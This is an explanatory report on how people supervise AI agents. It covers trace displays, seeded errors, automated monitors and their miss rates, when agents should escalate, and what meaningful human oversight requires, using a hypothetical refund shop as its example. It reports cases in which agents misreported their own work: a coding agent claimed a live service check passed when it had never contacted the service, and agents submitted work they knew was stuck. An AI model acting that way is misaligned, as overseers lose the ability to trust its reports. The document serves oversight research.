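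**Seeded errors**, which are planted to test whether reviewers catch them, can show when the other remedies are needed. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may try to improve their scores instead of their reviewing. Bainbridge opposed making a machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting it. An organization can reduce that risk by telling reviewers that it plants errors and showing them afterwards which ones were planted.

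Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command comes closest to a test for AI agents. It used a planted error to measure reviewers and an automated monitor as a separate reviewer, but it did not test whether planting errors, practice, rotation or breaks would have made the human reviewers better.

### Supervisors who have never done the work

These remedies all help preserve skills that somebody already has. A new clerk at the shop used to start with claims for missing parcels, learn what ordinary claims look like, and move on to damaged goods after a year. Once the agent handles the missing parcels, that first year of work disappears. Laws may require a competent person to oversee an AI system, but someone still has to train that person.

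A company may not notice for years that newcomers aren't learning the skills they need, because its experienced staff keep performance high. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on how people use AI mostly show them applying skills they already have, and reveal little about whether newcomers are acquiring those skills. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper claims only that current measurements would be bad at detecting an erosion of learning across the economy, not that AI is causing one.

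Experiments with beginners have had mixed results. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who practised with a code generator afterwards did as well without it as those who had never used it. A week later they did slightly better, though this could be chance. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those trained without it, but the study covered only six people.

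How learners use the AI may partly explain why the 2023 study's results differ from Shen and Tamkin's. The beginners in the 2023 study had to modify code by hand after generating it, so they could not leave all the work to the tool. AI can also create practice instead of replacing it. *AI Cosmos* (2026) tested a system that builds situations for people to practise in. People who used it had an immediate learning gain 0.56 standard deviations larger than people who used an ordinary assistant. Their advantage over people who used an AI set up to act as a teacher was 0.34 standard deviations, which was small enough to be due to chance.

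The refund shop has good material for such practice because it closes 10,000 requests a month and eventually learns the outcomes of many of them. A new supervisor could decide 200 old requests before seeing their outcomes. At six minutes each, this would take 20 hours. The set should include ordinary claims, known frauds and some of the agent's failures, so the trainee learns both the work and how the agent gets it wrong.

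Trainees can't learn from old cases how to recognise a fraud that nobody has tried yet. Bainbridge made the same point about plant simulators, which can reproduce only the faults their designers know about, and recommended teaching general strategies for investigating a problem. The shop could give a trainee a week of refunds in which something is wrong, without saying what, and see how they look for it.

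## What a supervisor needs to see

A trainee who searches a week of refunds for an unknown fault has to work from the record of what the agent did. A complete record, with every action, result and message from the run, can still be little help. The trainee needs a checkable record, which lets a person who doesn't yet know what is wrong find it in the time they have.

Suppose a customer paid $180 for a coffee machine, $130 by card and $50 with a gift card. The machine arrives broken, and the refund agent sends the whole $180 to the card, which turns the gift card into cash. The complete trace includes the order record, which lists both payments among sixty other fields, and ends with the message "refunded in full". A reviewer would probably find the mistake there only if they already suspected it. If the screen showed the two payments next to the refund, the mistake would be hard to miss.

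An engineer can test whether a trace is complete by comparing it with the payment system's logs. To test whether reviewers can check it, somebody has to give them runs with deliberately planted errors and measure what share of the errors they catch and how long they take.

### Writing speed and reading speed

Complete records are long because agents write faster than people read. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The median speed was 46.8 tokens a second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Long and colleagues put average adult reading speed at about 5.3 tokens a second, or 238 words a minute, so the agents wrote six to nine times as fast.

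The comparison is rough. About 41% of Codex's output was reasoning that was encrypted in the logs, so nobody could have read it, and agents write nothing while they wait for a tool. But the reading speed is for ordinary non-fiction, and most people read code more slowly. A supervisor also has to read what the tools return.

The average request took the agent 4.3 minutes and, by the study's averages, added about 15,700 tokens to the session, including tool results. A supervisor would need about 50 minutes to read all of that. A few very long requests raise the average, and the median request involved only two tool calls, which are easy to follow. For the long requests, a supervisor needs a selection of this material, and a poor selection can leave out the error.

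### Three studies of traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of what that selection should contain. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The agent operated a web browser through Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface that shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

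In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once with this full trace. Of the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes were wrong. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. In the incorrect pizza order, the participant believed the text, which listed three items added to the cart, although the browser showed two.

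All of this was in the trace. Participants complained that it was long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The second study compared three types of shorter summaries of finished runs, all of which the researchers made by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation version explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification version listed the requirements the answer had to satisfy and the assumptions the agent had made where it had no instructions, such as that a family buying a museum membership would bring no guests.

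| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 77% | 525 seconds |

The list of requirements did best and the flowchart worst, but each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants also took the longest with the list. They went back to the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, because they lost track of how the agent had worked. When ranking the displays, participants liked the full trace least but thought it was the best for checking, even though people using it in the first study had missed a lot.

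In the third study, the researchers attached the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Readers could click a requirement to see the passage or screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new design, and had about five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New design | Hedges' g |
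|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 |
| Time taken when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary. Participants found errors 41 seconds faster on average with the new design, and their times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62 gives about 0.66, close to the published 0.65, which includes the correction. The minus sign in the published figure means that participants took less time with the new design. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

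The effect on time was large but uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the design may have saved no time. The interval for the effect on confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero. The time saving also applies only to errors that participants found. Across all answers, the effect on time was −0.29.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either design. The new design's two extra correct judgements came from right answers, which people using the ordinary trace had sometimes rejected. The new design also made people surer of the answers they had wrongly accepted, which is bad for a supervisor, who normally decides whether to keep checking by how sure they feel.

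### Why a reasonable process misleads

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's steps seemed logical. The steps usually were logical. Most people would also visit the aquarium's website, find the prices and multiply by the number of visits, but the total is still wrong if one of the prices is a guess.

A reviewer learns little from seeing sensible steps if wrong runs look almost as sensible as right ones. Suppose the refund agent gets 800 of 1,000 refunds right, and its steps look sensible in 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. Then the steps look sensible for 760 right refunds and 180 wrong ones. A reviewer who sees sensible steps can be 81% sure that the refund is right, up from 80% before looking.

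Some participants also accepted an answer because it came with supporting evidence, though they had not opened all of it. Others checked the arithmetic, which was easy, and missed a mistake elsewhere. In the third study, a requirement got a green tick whenever the trace recorded it as satisfied, even if it was not. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reasoning may not show what drove its actions, so it is also weak reassurance.

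Looking at the agent's process helps when a step is missing. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the task required. It helps much less when the agent took the right step but did it badly, or never opened a better source. One participant in the third study said they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete.

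Some answers are wrong only for a particular user. In one study, aquarium prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. No display can mark such an answer right or wrong, but a list of assumptions at least shows the user that the agent made a choice.

### Finding facts faster

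Researchers have had more success helping people look things up. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard that shows agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. For each agent, the supervisor can view the run as a feed of events, a timeline of how long each activity took, or a log of commands.

Eight participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two traces, one viewed in AgentGUI and the other in the dashboard that came with the agent. With AgentGUI they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 (38% less) and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%. Part of the accuracy gap is due to one participant who scored only 50% with the agent's dashboard. AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about the files the agent had produced and how it had spent its time.

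The quiz had factual questions and included guidance on where to look. A person who was asked how the customer paid for the coffee machine would probably find the gift card within a minute or two, but nobody asks the supervisor that question. AgentGUI is good evidence that a better layout speeds up a check once a person knows what to check, but it provides little evidence about whether they would think to check it.

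AgentGUI also has an automated monitor that splits a task into criteria, looks for evidence that the agent has satisfied each one, and sends the agent back to work if any are unmet. In one test, agents had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient's records. A single audit raised one small model's completion rate from 44% to 78%, but the scoring program checked only that the files existed, not whether their contents were correct.

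### Linking decisions to evidence

If a supervisor doesn't know what to ask, a monitor might point out the decisions that deserve a question. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well language models do this in software work. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, contains three tests with 100 examples each:

- **SpecGAP** removes several requirements from the description of a program. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the description no longer settles, such as how to score unanswered questions.
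- **SilentSwap** changes five behaviours in a program so that they contradict its documentation but still pass the existing tests. For example, the program might accept answers with a similar meaning where the documentation requires an exact match.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real coding sessions and stops each one just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to name the decision that most needed the user's attention and cite the evidence. In one session, the agent's clean-up risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

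The researchers also built an evidence graph, which reorganises the record before the monitor reads it. A program splits the record into pieces and gives each one an identifier that leads back to the original. It then groups the pieces that belong to one activity. In a coding session, a group contains what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported. Finally, the program collects related groups and links them. The program uses no language model, so it can't invent evidence, but the monitor still has to decide what matters.

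In the coffee machine example, one group could contain the customer's request, the order record, the $180 payment and the message "refunded in full". A monitor that detected the conflict could cite the order record and the payment, and the supervisor could open both.

All eight models tested often missed the relevant evidence. When they read the original sessions in FeedbackTrace, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. With the graph, they did so in 37% to 61% of cases, so even the best models cited none of the right evidence in 39% of cases. The graph seems most useful for long sessions. In the longest third, it raised the average for three of the models from 42% to 53%.

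Sun and colleagues then examined the failures of those three models. Even with the graph, each model failed to identify or fully explain the decision in 55 to 59 of the 100 sessions, as scored by one of the two automated judges. In every failure, the text the model had received included the relevant events, so the model, like the reviewers of the aquarium runs, missed what was important in a complete record.

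A monitor can also miss very little by flagging almost everything. In a separate test on real sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna with the graph flagged 94% of the sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 84% of those that didn't. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%, respectively. If the refund shop used a monitor with GLM-5.3's rates, and 100 of its 10,000 monthly requests contained a decision worth checking, the monitor would flag 54 of those and 1,584 others. Only about one flag in 30 would be useful. At two minutes a flag, the supervisor would spend about 55 hours a month reviewing the flags and would not see the other 46 decisions.

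FeedbackTrace includes only decisions that someone noticed, a limitation it shares with Tang and colleagues' count of failures. Human reviewers checked the benchmark's reference answers, but the researchers did not test whether people supervise better with the graph.

In five worked examples, the researchers gave Codex the graph as a tool for reviewing its own work. In one example, Codex reported without the graph that a check of a live online service had passed, but with the graph it discovered that the response had come from storage and that it had never contacted the service. The researchers ran each example only once with the graph and once without, so the examples illustrate the idea but don't measure how often it works.

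### Making people think before they accept

Some designs slow the reviewer down on purpose. They add steps at the moment of decision that push the reviewer to reason instead of relying on a quick impression. Psychologists call these steps cognitive forcing functions, and Mitchell and colleagues propose several for AI agents.

One suggestion is to have supervisors record their own view before they see the agent's. A supervisor reviewing a refund would enter an amount before the agent's figure appeared, which prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number seen. Another is to ask for reasons at high-stakes moments, with questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" A third is batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. This interrupts supervisors less often and lets them compare related actions,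 such as ten damage claims that all use the same photograph.

Mitchell and colleagues did not test these devices on people who supervise agents. The best evidence for recording one's own view comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which reports an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, suggested replacements.

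One group had no AI. Two groups saw the AI's suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence level when it was uncertain. The other three groups each had a different forcing function. One decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise its answer, one waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and one had to click to see it.

Taken together, the forcing functions reduced overreliance compared with the explanations alone, but people still followed wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better without help. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so the reviewers who most need forcing functions may benefit least.

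Judging photographs of meals is very different from supervising an agent, and participants had no chance to tire of the devices over months of work. A supervisor who has to enter an amount 500 times a month may start entering any number the system accepts. Developers who dislike permission prompts already switch them off. An employer can forbid that, but it can't make supervisors think about each answer they enter.

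It therefore makes sense to add extra steps only in cases that justify them. If entering an amount first adds a minute to each request, the shop would spend about eight hours a month on this step for the 500 refunds above $200, compared with 167 hours for all 10,000 requests.

### A screen for the refund supervisor

On a screen designed around these findings, the coffee machine refund might look like this:

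| Requirement | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The customer bought the machine from the shop | Met | Order record |
| The machine arrived damaged | Unknown | Customer's photograph |
| The refund does not exceed the price | Met | $180 paid, $180 refunded |
| Each payment goes back to its original source | Contradicted | $130 paid by card and $50 by gift card, $180 refunded to the card |

The requirements come first because a summary of requirements had the highest catch rate in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. A program fills in each status from the order and payment records, never from the agent's account, because a tick based on a false claim may be worse than no tick. If the program can't judge whether a requirement was met, as with the photograph, the status stays unknown until the supervisor opens the evidence.

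Below the requirements, the screen lists the agent's assumptions and anything it looked for but couldn't find. Here it would show that the agent assumed the photograph was of this machine, and that it found no damage report from the courier. The list is there because in the aquarium runs the agent replaced a missing price with a guess, and half the participants affected didn't notice. Some assumptions are serious enough that the agent should stop and ask, but the supervisor still needs to see the rest.

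Every entry links to the exact record behind it. Participants in the AgentGUI study saved 55 seconds a question, which suggests that easy lookups are worth providing, especially for someone who reads 300 traces a month. One more click opens the full trace, because participants who saw only the list lost the context. The screen has no flowchart of the agent's steps, which for this refund would show five reasonable-looking steps in a row.

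It also leaves out the agent's confidence in its own work. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, newer models were not consistently better than older ones at assigning higher confidence to their successes than to their failures.

For refunds above $200, the supervisor enters a figure before seeing the agent's, as the experiment with the meals suggests. Smaller refunds appear in groups with similar claims, so that the supervisor can more easily notice repeated wording or photographs. There is little direct evidence for this grouping, but it is very easy to try.

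A monitor's flags can help order the queue, but the supervisor should see the 300 randomly sampled requests without them. Otherwise the supervisor may assume that an unflagged request is fine, even though the monitors in AgentMonBench missed many decisions.

A strip along the top compares the number of refunds in the past hour with the usual number and has a button that pauses payments. During the courier's outage, the unusual total would alert the supervisor much earlier than any single refund would. Developers who used ParallelPilot's dashboard also reported being better at noticing when an agent needed them.

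### Errors that nobody suspects

None of these studies shows that an interface helps people catch more of an agent's errors that they did not already suspect. The best-tested design for finding such errors did not change the catch rate. The meal experiment did reduce how often people accepted wrong suggestions, but each suggestion was a single answer, not the result of a long run.

These studies also haven't shown that a system can write a good list of requirements and assumptions by itself. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. A shop would need software to do it for thousands of refunds. A model that overlooks a decision when it monitors a run would probably also leave that decision off the list, so the supervisor would see a short, tidy list without its most important item.

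People supervised live agents in the first trace study and the ParallelPilot test, but the other experiments with people used finished runs or single suggestions. All the sessions were short, and no experiment measured whether a better display leads people to stop a bad run in time or still helps after three months of daily use.

A shop could answer part of this with its own records. It could seed old refunds with errors, divide them at random between the ordinary trace and the new screen, and record how many errors the reviewers caught, how many good refunds they rejected and how sure they were each time. The test would have to be much larger than those so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54% to 65%, the shop would need about 300 independent judgements of bad refunds with each display, compared with the 24 that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had.

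## When an agent should stop and ask

A good screen helps a supervisor only while they are looking at it. An agent can also escalate, which means deciding to stop and bring a matter to a person. The refund agent might do this when it can't tell whether a photograph shows water damage or a reflection.

A fixed permission rule also makes an agent stop, but a person decides in advance when it must. Anthropic lets users of its apps set each type of action to always allow, needs approval or block, so an agent might read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation. Similarly, the shop requires a person to approve refunds above $200, so the agent must wait for approval of a $250 refund even if it has no doubts, but can issue a $190 refund it is unsure of. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, notes that a command can be harmless in one workflow and unacceptable in another. An agent that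 decides when to escalate can take such circumstances into account, but only if it notices them.

Some messages look like questions but are notifications, because the agent will act even if nobody replies. For example, an agent might write "I will refund $180 in ten minutes unless you object". If the supervisor doesn't reply, they have had a chance to veto the refund but haven't approved it.

### When a question is worth its cost

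Suppose the agent's choice is wrong with probability p, a wrong choice loses L dollars, the person corrects a wrong choice with probability c, and the interruption costs k dollars. If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the expected loss is p × (1 − c) × L, plus k. Asking is cheaper when:

p × c × L > k

Suppose an agent is considering a $400 refund that has a 2% chance of being wrong, and its supervisor corrects half of the wrong ones. Asking prevents an expected loss of 2% × 50% × $400 = $4. If the interruption costs $3 (six minutes at $30 an hour), the agent should ask. But if the supervisor catches only 13.6% of errors, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, asking prevents an expected loss of only about $1.09, which is less than the interruption costs.

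| | Expected loss from a wrong refund | Interruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't ask | $8.00 | $0 | $8.00 |
| It asks someone who catches 50% | $4.00 | $3.00 | $7.00 |
| It asks someone who catches 13.6% | $6.91 | $3.00 | $9.91 |

Asking the inattentive supervisor is worse than not asking, and would be better only if the chance of a wrong refund were above 5.5%.

The formula compares asking only with going ahead, so a large possible loss can make almost any question seem worth asking, even one that removes little of the risk. With $40,000 at stake, asking the inattentive supervisor costs $3 and reduces the expected loss by $109, from $800 to $691. For a loss that size, the shop should also consider a spending limit, a delay or a more careful reviewer.

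The formula also assumes that the supervisor never overrules a correct choice. If the supervisor wrongly refuses 1% of correct refunds, and each refusal costs the shop $100, these mistakes add about $0.98 to the cost of each question. That cancels almost all of the $1 gained by asking the attentive supervisor.

### Horvitz's two thresholds

The idea of weighing whether a question is worth asking is older than AI agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with its best guess filled in.

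Horvitz gives each possible outcome a value from 0 to 1. The values below are invented for illustration:

| | The user wants a meeting | The user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Act | 1 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants a meeting, doing nothing is worth 0.3p + (1 − p), asking is worth 0.8p + 0.6(1 − p), and acting is worth p. With these values, LookOut should do nothing when p is below 44%, ask when it is between 44% and 75%, and act when it is above 75%. The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, so LookOut should require a higher probability before it opens one.

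LookOut's users knew whether they wanted a meeting, so Horvitz didn't need to estimate how often they would catch the system's mistakes. That estimate is needed when a supervisor has to judge whether a photograph is genuine, because the supervisor may not know the answer.

### Why Claude Code stops

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons in a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

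| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Anthropic takes the increase in stops on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. The company trains for this by rewarding Claude for pausing instead of assuming in ambiguous situations. But it warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures. Complex tasks also involve more decisions, so even an agent that stopped at random would stop more often on them. Some stops required little judgement, since an agent without a password has to ask for it.

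To find out whether an agent asks at the right moments, researchers need tasks in which they know what it should ask.

### A confidently wrong agent

An agent has to estimate its own chance of being wrong, and if the estimate is too low, it may not ask the question that would have corrected it. Suppose a refund agent has misread the policy and thinks a $400 refund has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, when the real chance is 20%. With a supervisor who catches half of the errors, asking would be worth $40, but the agent values it at 20 cents and issues the refund without asking.

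Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents stop and ask for help on 300 software and database tasks. They created three to five gaps in each task by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. For example, one database request asked for the number of quick pit stops without defining "quick". The agent could get the missing information only by asking a simulated person.

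With all the information provided, four leading models from early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When information was missing and they had to decide what to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4's questions covered 23% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6's covered 61%. The test is harsher than most everyday work because it uses only gaps that an agent can't fill by guessing, and the agent must resolve all of them to pass.

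Asking every question at the start would not solve the problem. When Opus 4.6 could read the task description but not the database, it found only 11% of the gaps, so it had to start working to discover most of what it didn't know.

Training seems to help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for questions that addressed a real gap and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, so it had learned more than what to ask about databases.

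An agent that doesn't know it is wrong will not ask, so the shop also needs checks that run whether or not the agent has doubts.

### Checks at planned points

An agent can pause after a set number of steps so that a person can confirm its work so far. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied how often it should do this. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as booking a hotel. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When a result was wrong, participants usually went back through the run to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited for it to redo the work from there.

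The researchers turned this pattern into a model. For each possible next check, it adds up:

time to confirm + expected time to find, correct and redo any errors + expected time for the rest of the task

Frequent checks take time but leave less work to redo. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the checks that minimize the total time spent checking and redoing work. For one 16-step task, that meant checking almost every step when accuracy per step was 70% or lower, and only at the end when it was 99%.

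Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. With the planned checks, tasks took an average of 229 seconds, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Of the participants, 81% preferred the planned checks.

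The average saving would probably be smaller in practice, because every run in the comparison contained an error. At the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks would only slow those runs down. The researchers also assumed that people recognise an error when they check, but participants in the first study failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

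The model accounted only for time lost, so paying the wrong person counted the same as any other mistake that took as long to fix. The researchers suggest adding mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### Questions that train people to click yes

The formula treats each question separately, but every question can make the supervisor less attentive to the next. Suppose the refund agent asks 20 questions a day about $400 refunds with a 5% chance of being wrong, and the supervisor catches half of the errors. The agent then starts asking about 80 more $400 refunds, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. At a 50% catch rate, each extra question is worth $4 and costs $3. But if the extra questions reduce the supervisor's catch rate to 13.6%, the shop is worse off:

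| Questions a day | Catch rate | Expected loss prevented | Cost of interruptions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | $200 | $60 | $140 |
| 100 | 13.6% | $141 | $300 | −$159 |

Before asking a question, an agent should consider that it will leave the supervisor less attention for later ones. Unnecessary questions waste that attention, and agents ask many of them. On the software tasks in HiL-Bench, only 26% of Opus 4.6's questions addressed a real gap.

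How an agent asks may also matter. A supervisor can't answer "Should the $50 go back to the gift card or to the bank card?" by clicking yes. They could still habitually choose the first option, so the shop should vary the order of the options and occasionally include a question with a known answer.

### A sleeping supervisor

If the agent asks at 11 p.m. and the supervisor wakes at 7 a.m., asking delays the decision by eight hours. For the $400 refund, asking the attentive supervisor saves a net $1, so waiting makes sense only if the delay costs less than that. The agent could also phone someone. If waking them costs $50 and they correct half of the wrong choices, a call is worthwhile when the expected loss, p × L, is above $100.

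The agent also needs to know what to do if nobody answers. LookOut waited for a while and then withdrew its offer, which was safe because the user could still open the calendar. The refund agent should keep holding the payment, since paying without a reply would turn its request for approval into a notification. Waiting can also be dangerous, as when an agent has moved half of a live database, so the supervisor should decide what the agent should do in such a case before leaving it unattended.

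An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled several agents that share one person who is available only some of the time. In their model, a waiting agent can do work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also search old records, and if it finds the answer there, it withdraws the question.

Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 21% chance, and after two, 14%.

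An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it works. The refund agent should therefore send its question before the supervisor leaves for the day, even if it hasn't finished searching. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, a policy that accounted for how the agents' questions delayed one another reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. But they assume that the person always answers correctly, so their results don't cover a supervisor who clicks yes without checking.

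An answer can also come too late to be useful. For *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues gave agents missing information at different points in a run. On one set of short tasks, agents that never learned the goal completed 40% in at least one of three attempts. Agents that learned it a tenth of the way through completed 78%, but by 70% of the way through, learning it no longer helped. On code repairs, however, learning the goal helped even near the end. An agent that works overnight while waiting for an answer should do only work that doesn't depend on that answer, or it may spend eight hours building the wrong thing.

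### What an honest report must contain

In the morning, the supervisor needs to know what happened overnight. A report can be true and still mislead them. When the refund agent sent all $180 for the broken coffee machine to the customer's bank card, "refunded in full" was accurate but left out that $50 should have gone back to a gift card. An honest report on a run like that might contain:

| Part | Example |
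|---|---|
| Result | Paid $180 to the customer's bank card |
| Failure | The gift-card system rejected a $50 payment twice |
| Departure from the plan | The plan was to return $50 to the gift card |
| Assumption | The photograph shows this machine |
| Not checked | The courier's damage record, because its website was down |

Some agents give inaccurate reports because they lack correct information about what they did. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent's list of actions included a click on 4 July, while the screenshot showed 9 July. Another agent reported adding groceries that were missing from the final cart. Asking such an agent to be honest won't help much, so the shop has to compare its reports with the payment records.

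Other agents notice problems but leave them out of their reports. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures in their benchmark. In 45% of the Opus 4.6 failures that the model classed as alignment failures, the agent recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. An agent in that position should state its doubt at the top of its report.

Too much disclosure can also hide a problem. Few supervisors will read forty assumptions for every refund, so the agent should list those with the largest expected loss (p × L) first. Since the agent may misjudge that loss, the shop should require it to report some items every time, such as a payment to a new account or a skipped identity check.

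How an organization measures agents can discourage honest reports. Trinh and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually score a lucky guess the same as a careful question. Similarly, an organization that counts only closed cases gives an agent no credit for admitting that it couldn't finish one. The organization should record failures the agent disclosed separately from those it didn't.

The shop can test this by making the gift-card system fail in a practice environment and checking whether the agent reports the failure. The shop should repeat the test many times, because a few honest reports would be weak evidence.

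## Whether supervision at a distance still counts as human oversight

The agent has already paid the refunds by the time the supervisor reads an honest report in the morning. Many laws and company policies require human oversight of AI, and it isn't obvious that reading about decisions afterwards qualifies. The answer matters more when a mistake costs someone their income. For example, a second agent might decide 10,000 claims for unemployment benefit a month, reading each application, checking the claimant's work history and granting or refusing the benefit.

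### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly reducing risk. They argue that a person is effective at this only if they have:

- **Causal power.** They can change what the system does or what results from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives them no such power.
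- **Epistemic access.** They know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a response, though they don't need to know everything.
- **Self-control.** They can decide what to do and follow through, which includes staying attentive. Watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles might be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** They want to reduce the risk, while giving other interests due weight. A welfare officer who has to write a report every time they overrule the agent may prefer to let a wrong refusal stand.

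All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the case. Being able to reverse a mistake within a week may be enough for a $30 refund, but not for a benefit payment that a family needs for rent.

Sterz and colleagues also hold that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what they oversee. If they are right, someone who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent a harm can't provide proper oversight and can't fairly be blamed for that harm.

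### Tracking and tracing

Control can also depend on people who are not watching at all. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed an account of such control for the debate over autonomous weapons. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

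**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, and would act differently if they changed. The paper describes an image classifier that got good results at distinguishing wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background. The welfare agent might learn to refuse applications with handwritten letters because past frauds often included them. To check, the office could resubmit old claims with the same facts in typed letters and see whether any decisions change.

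**Tracing** means that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. That person doesn't have to be present when harm happens. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive.

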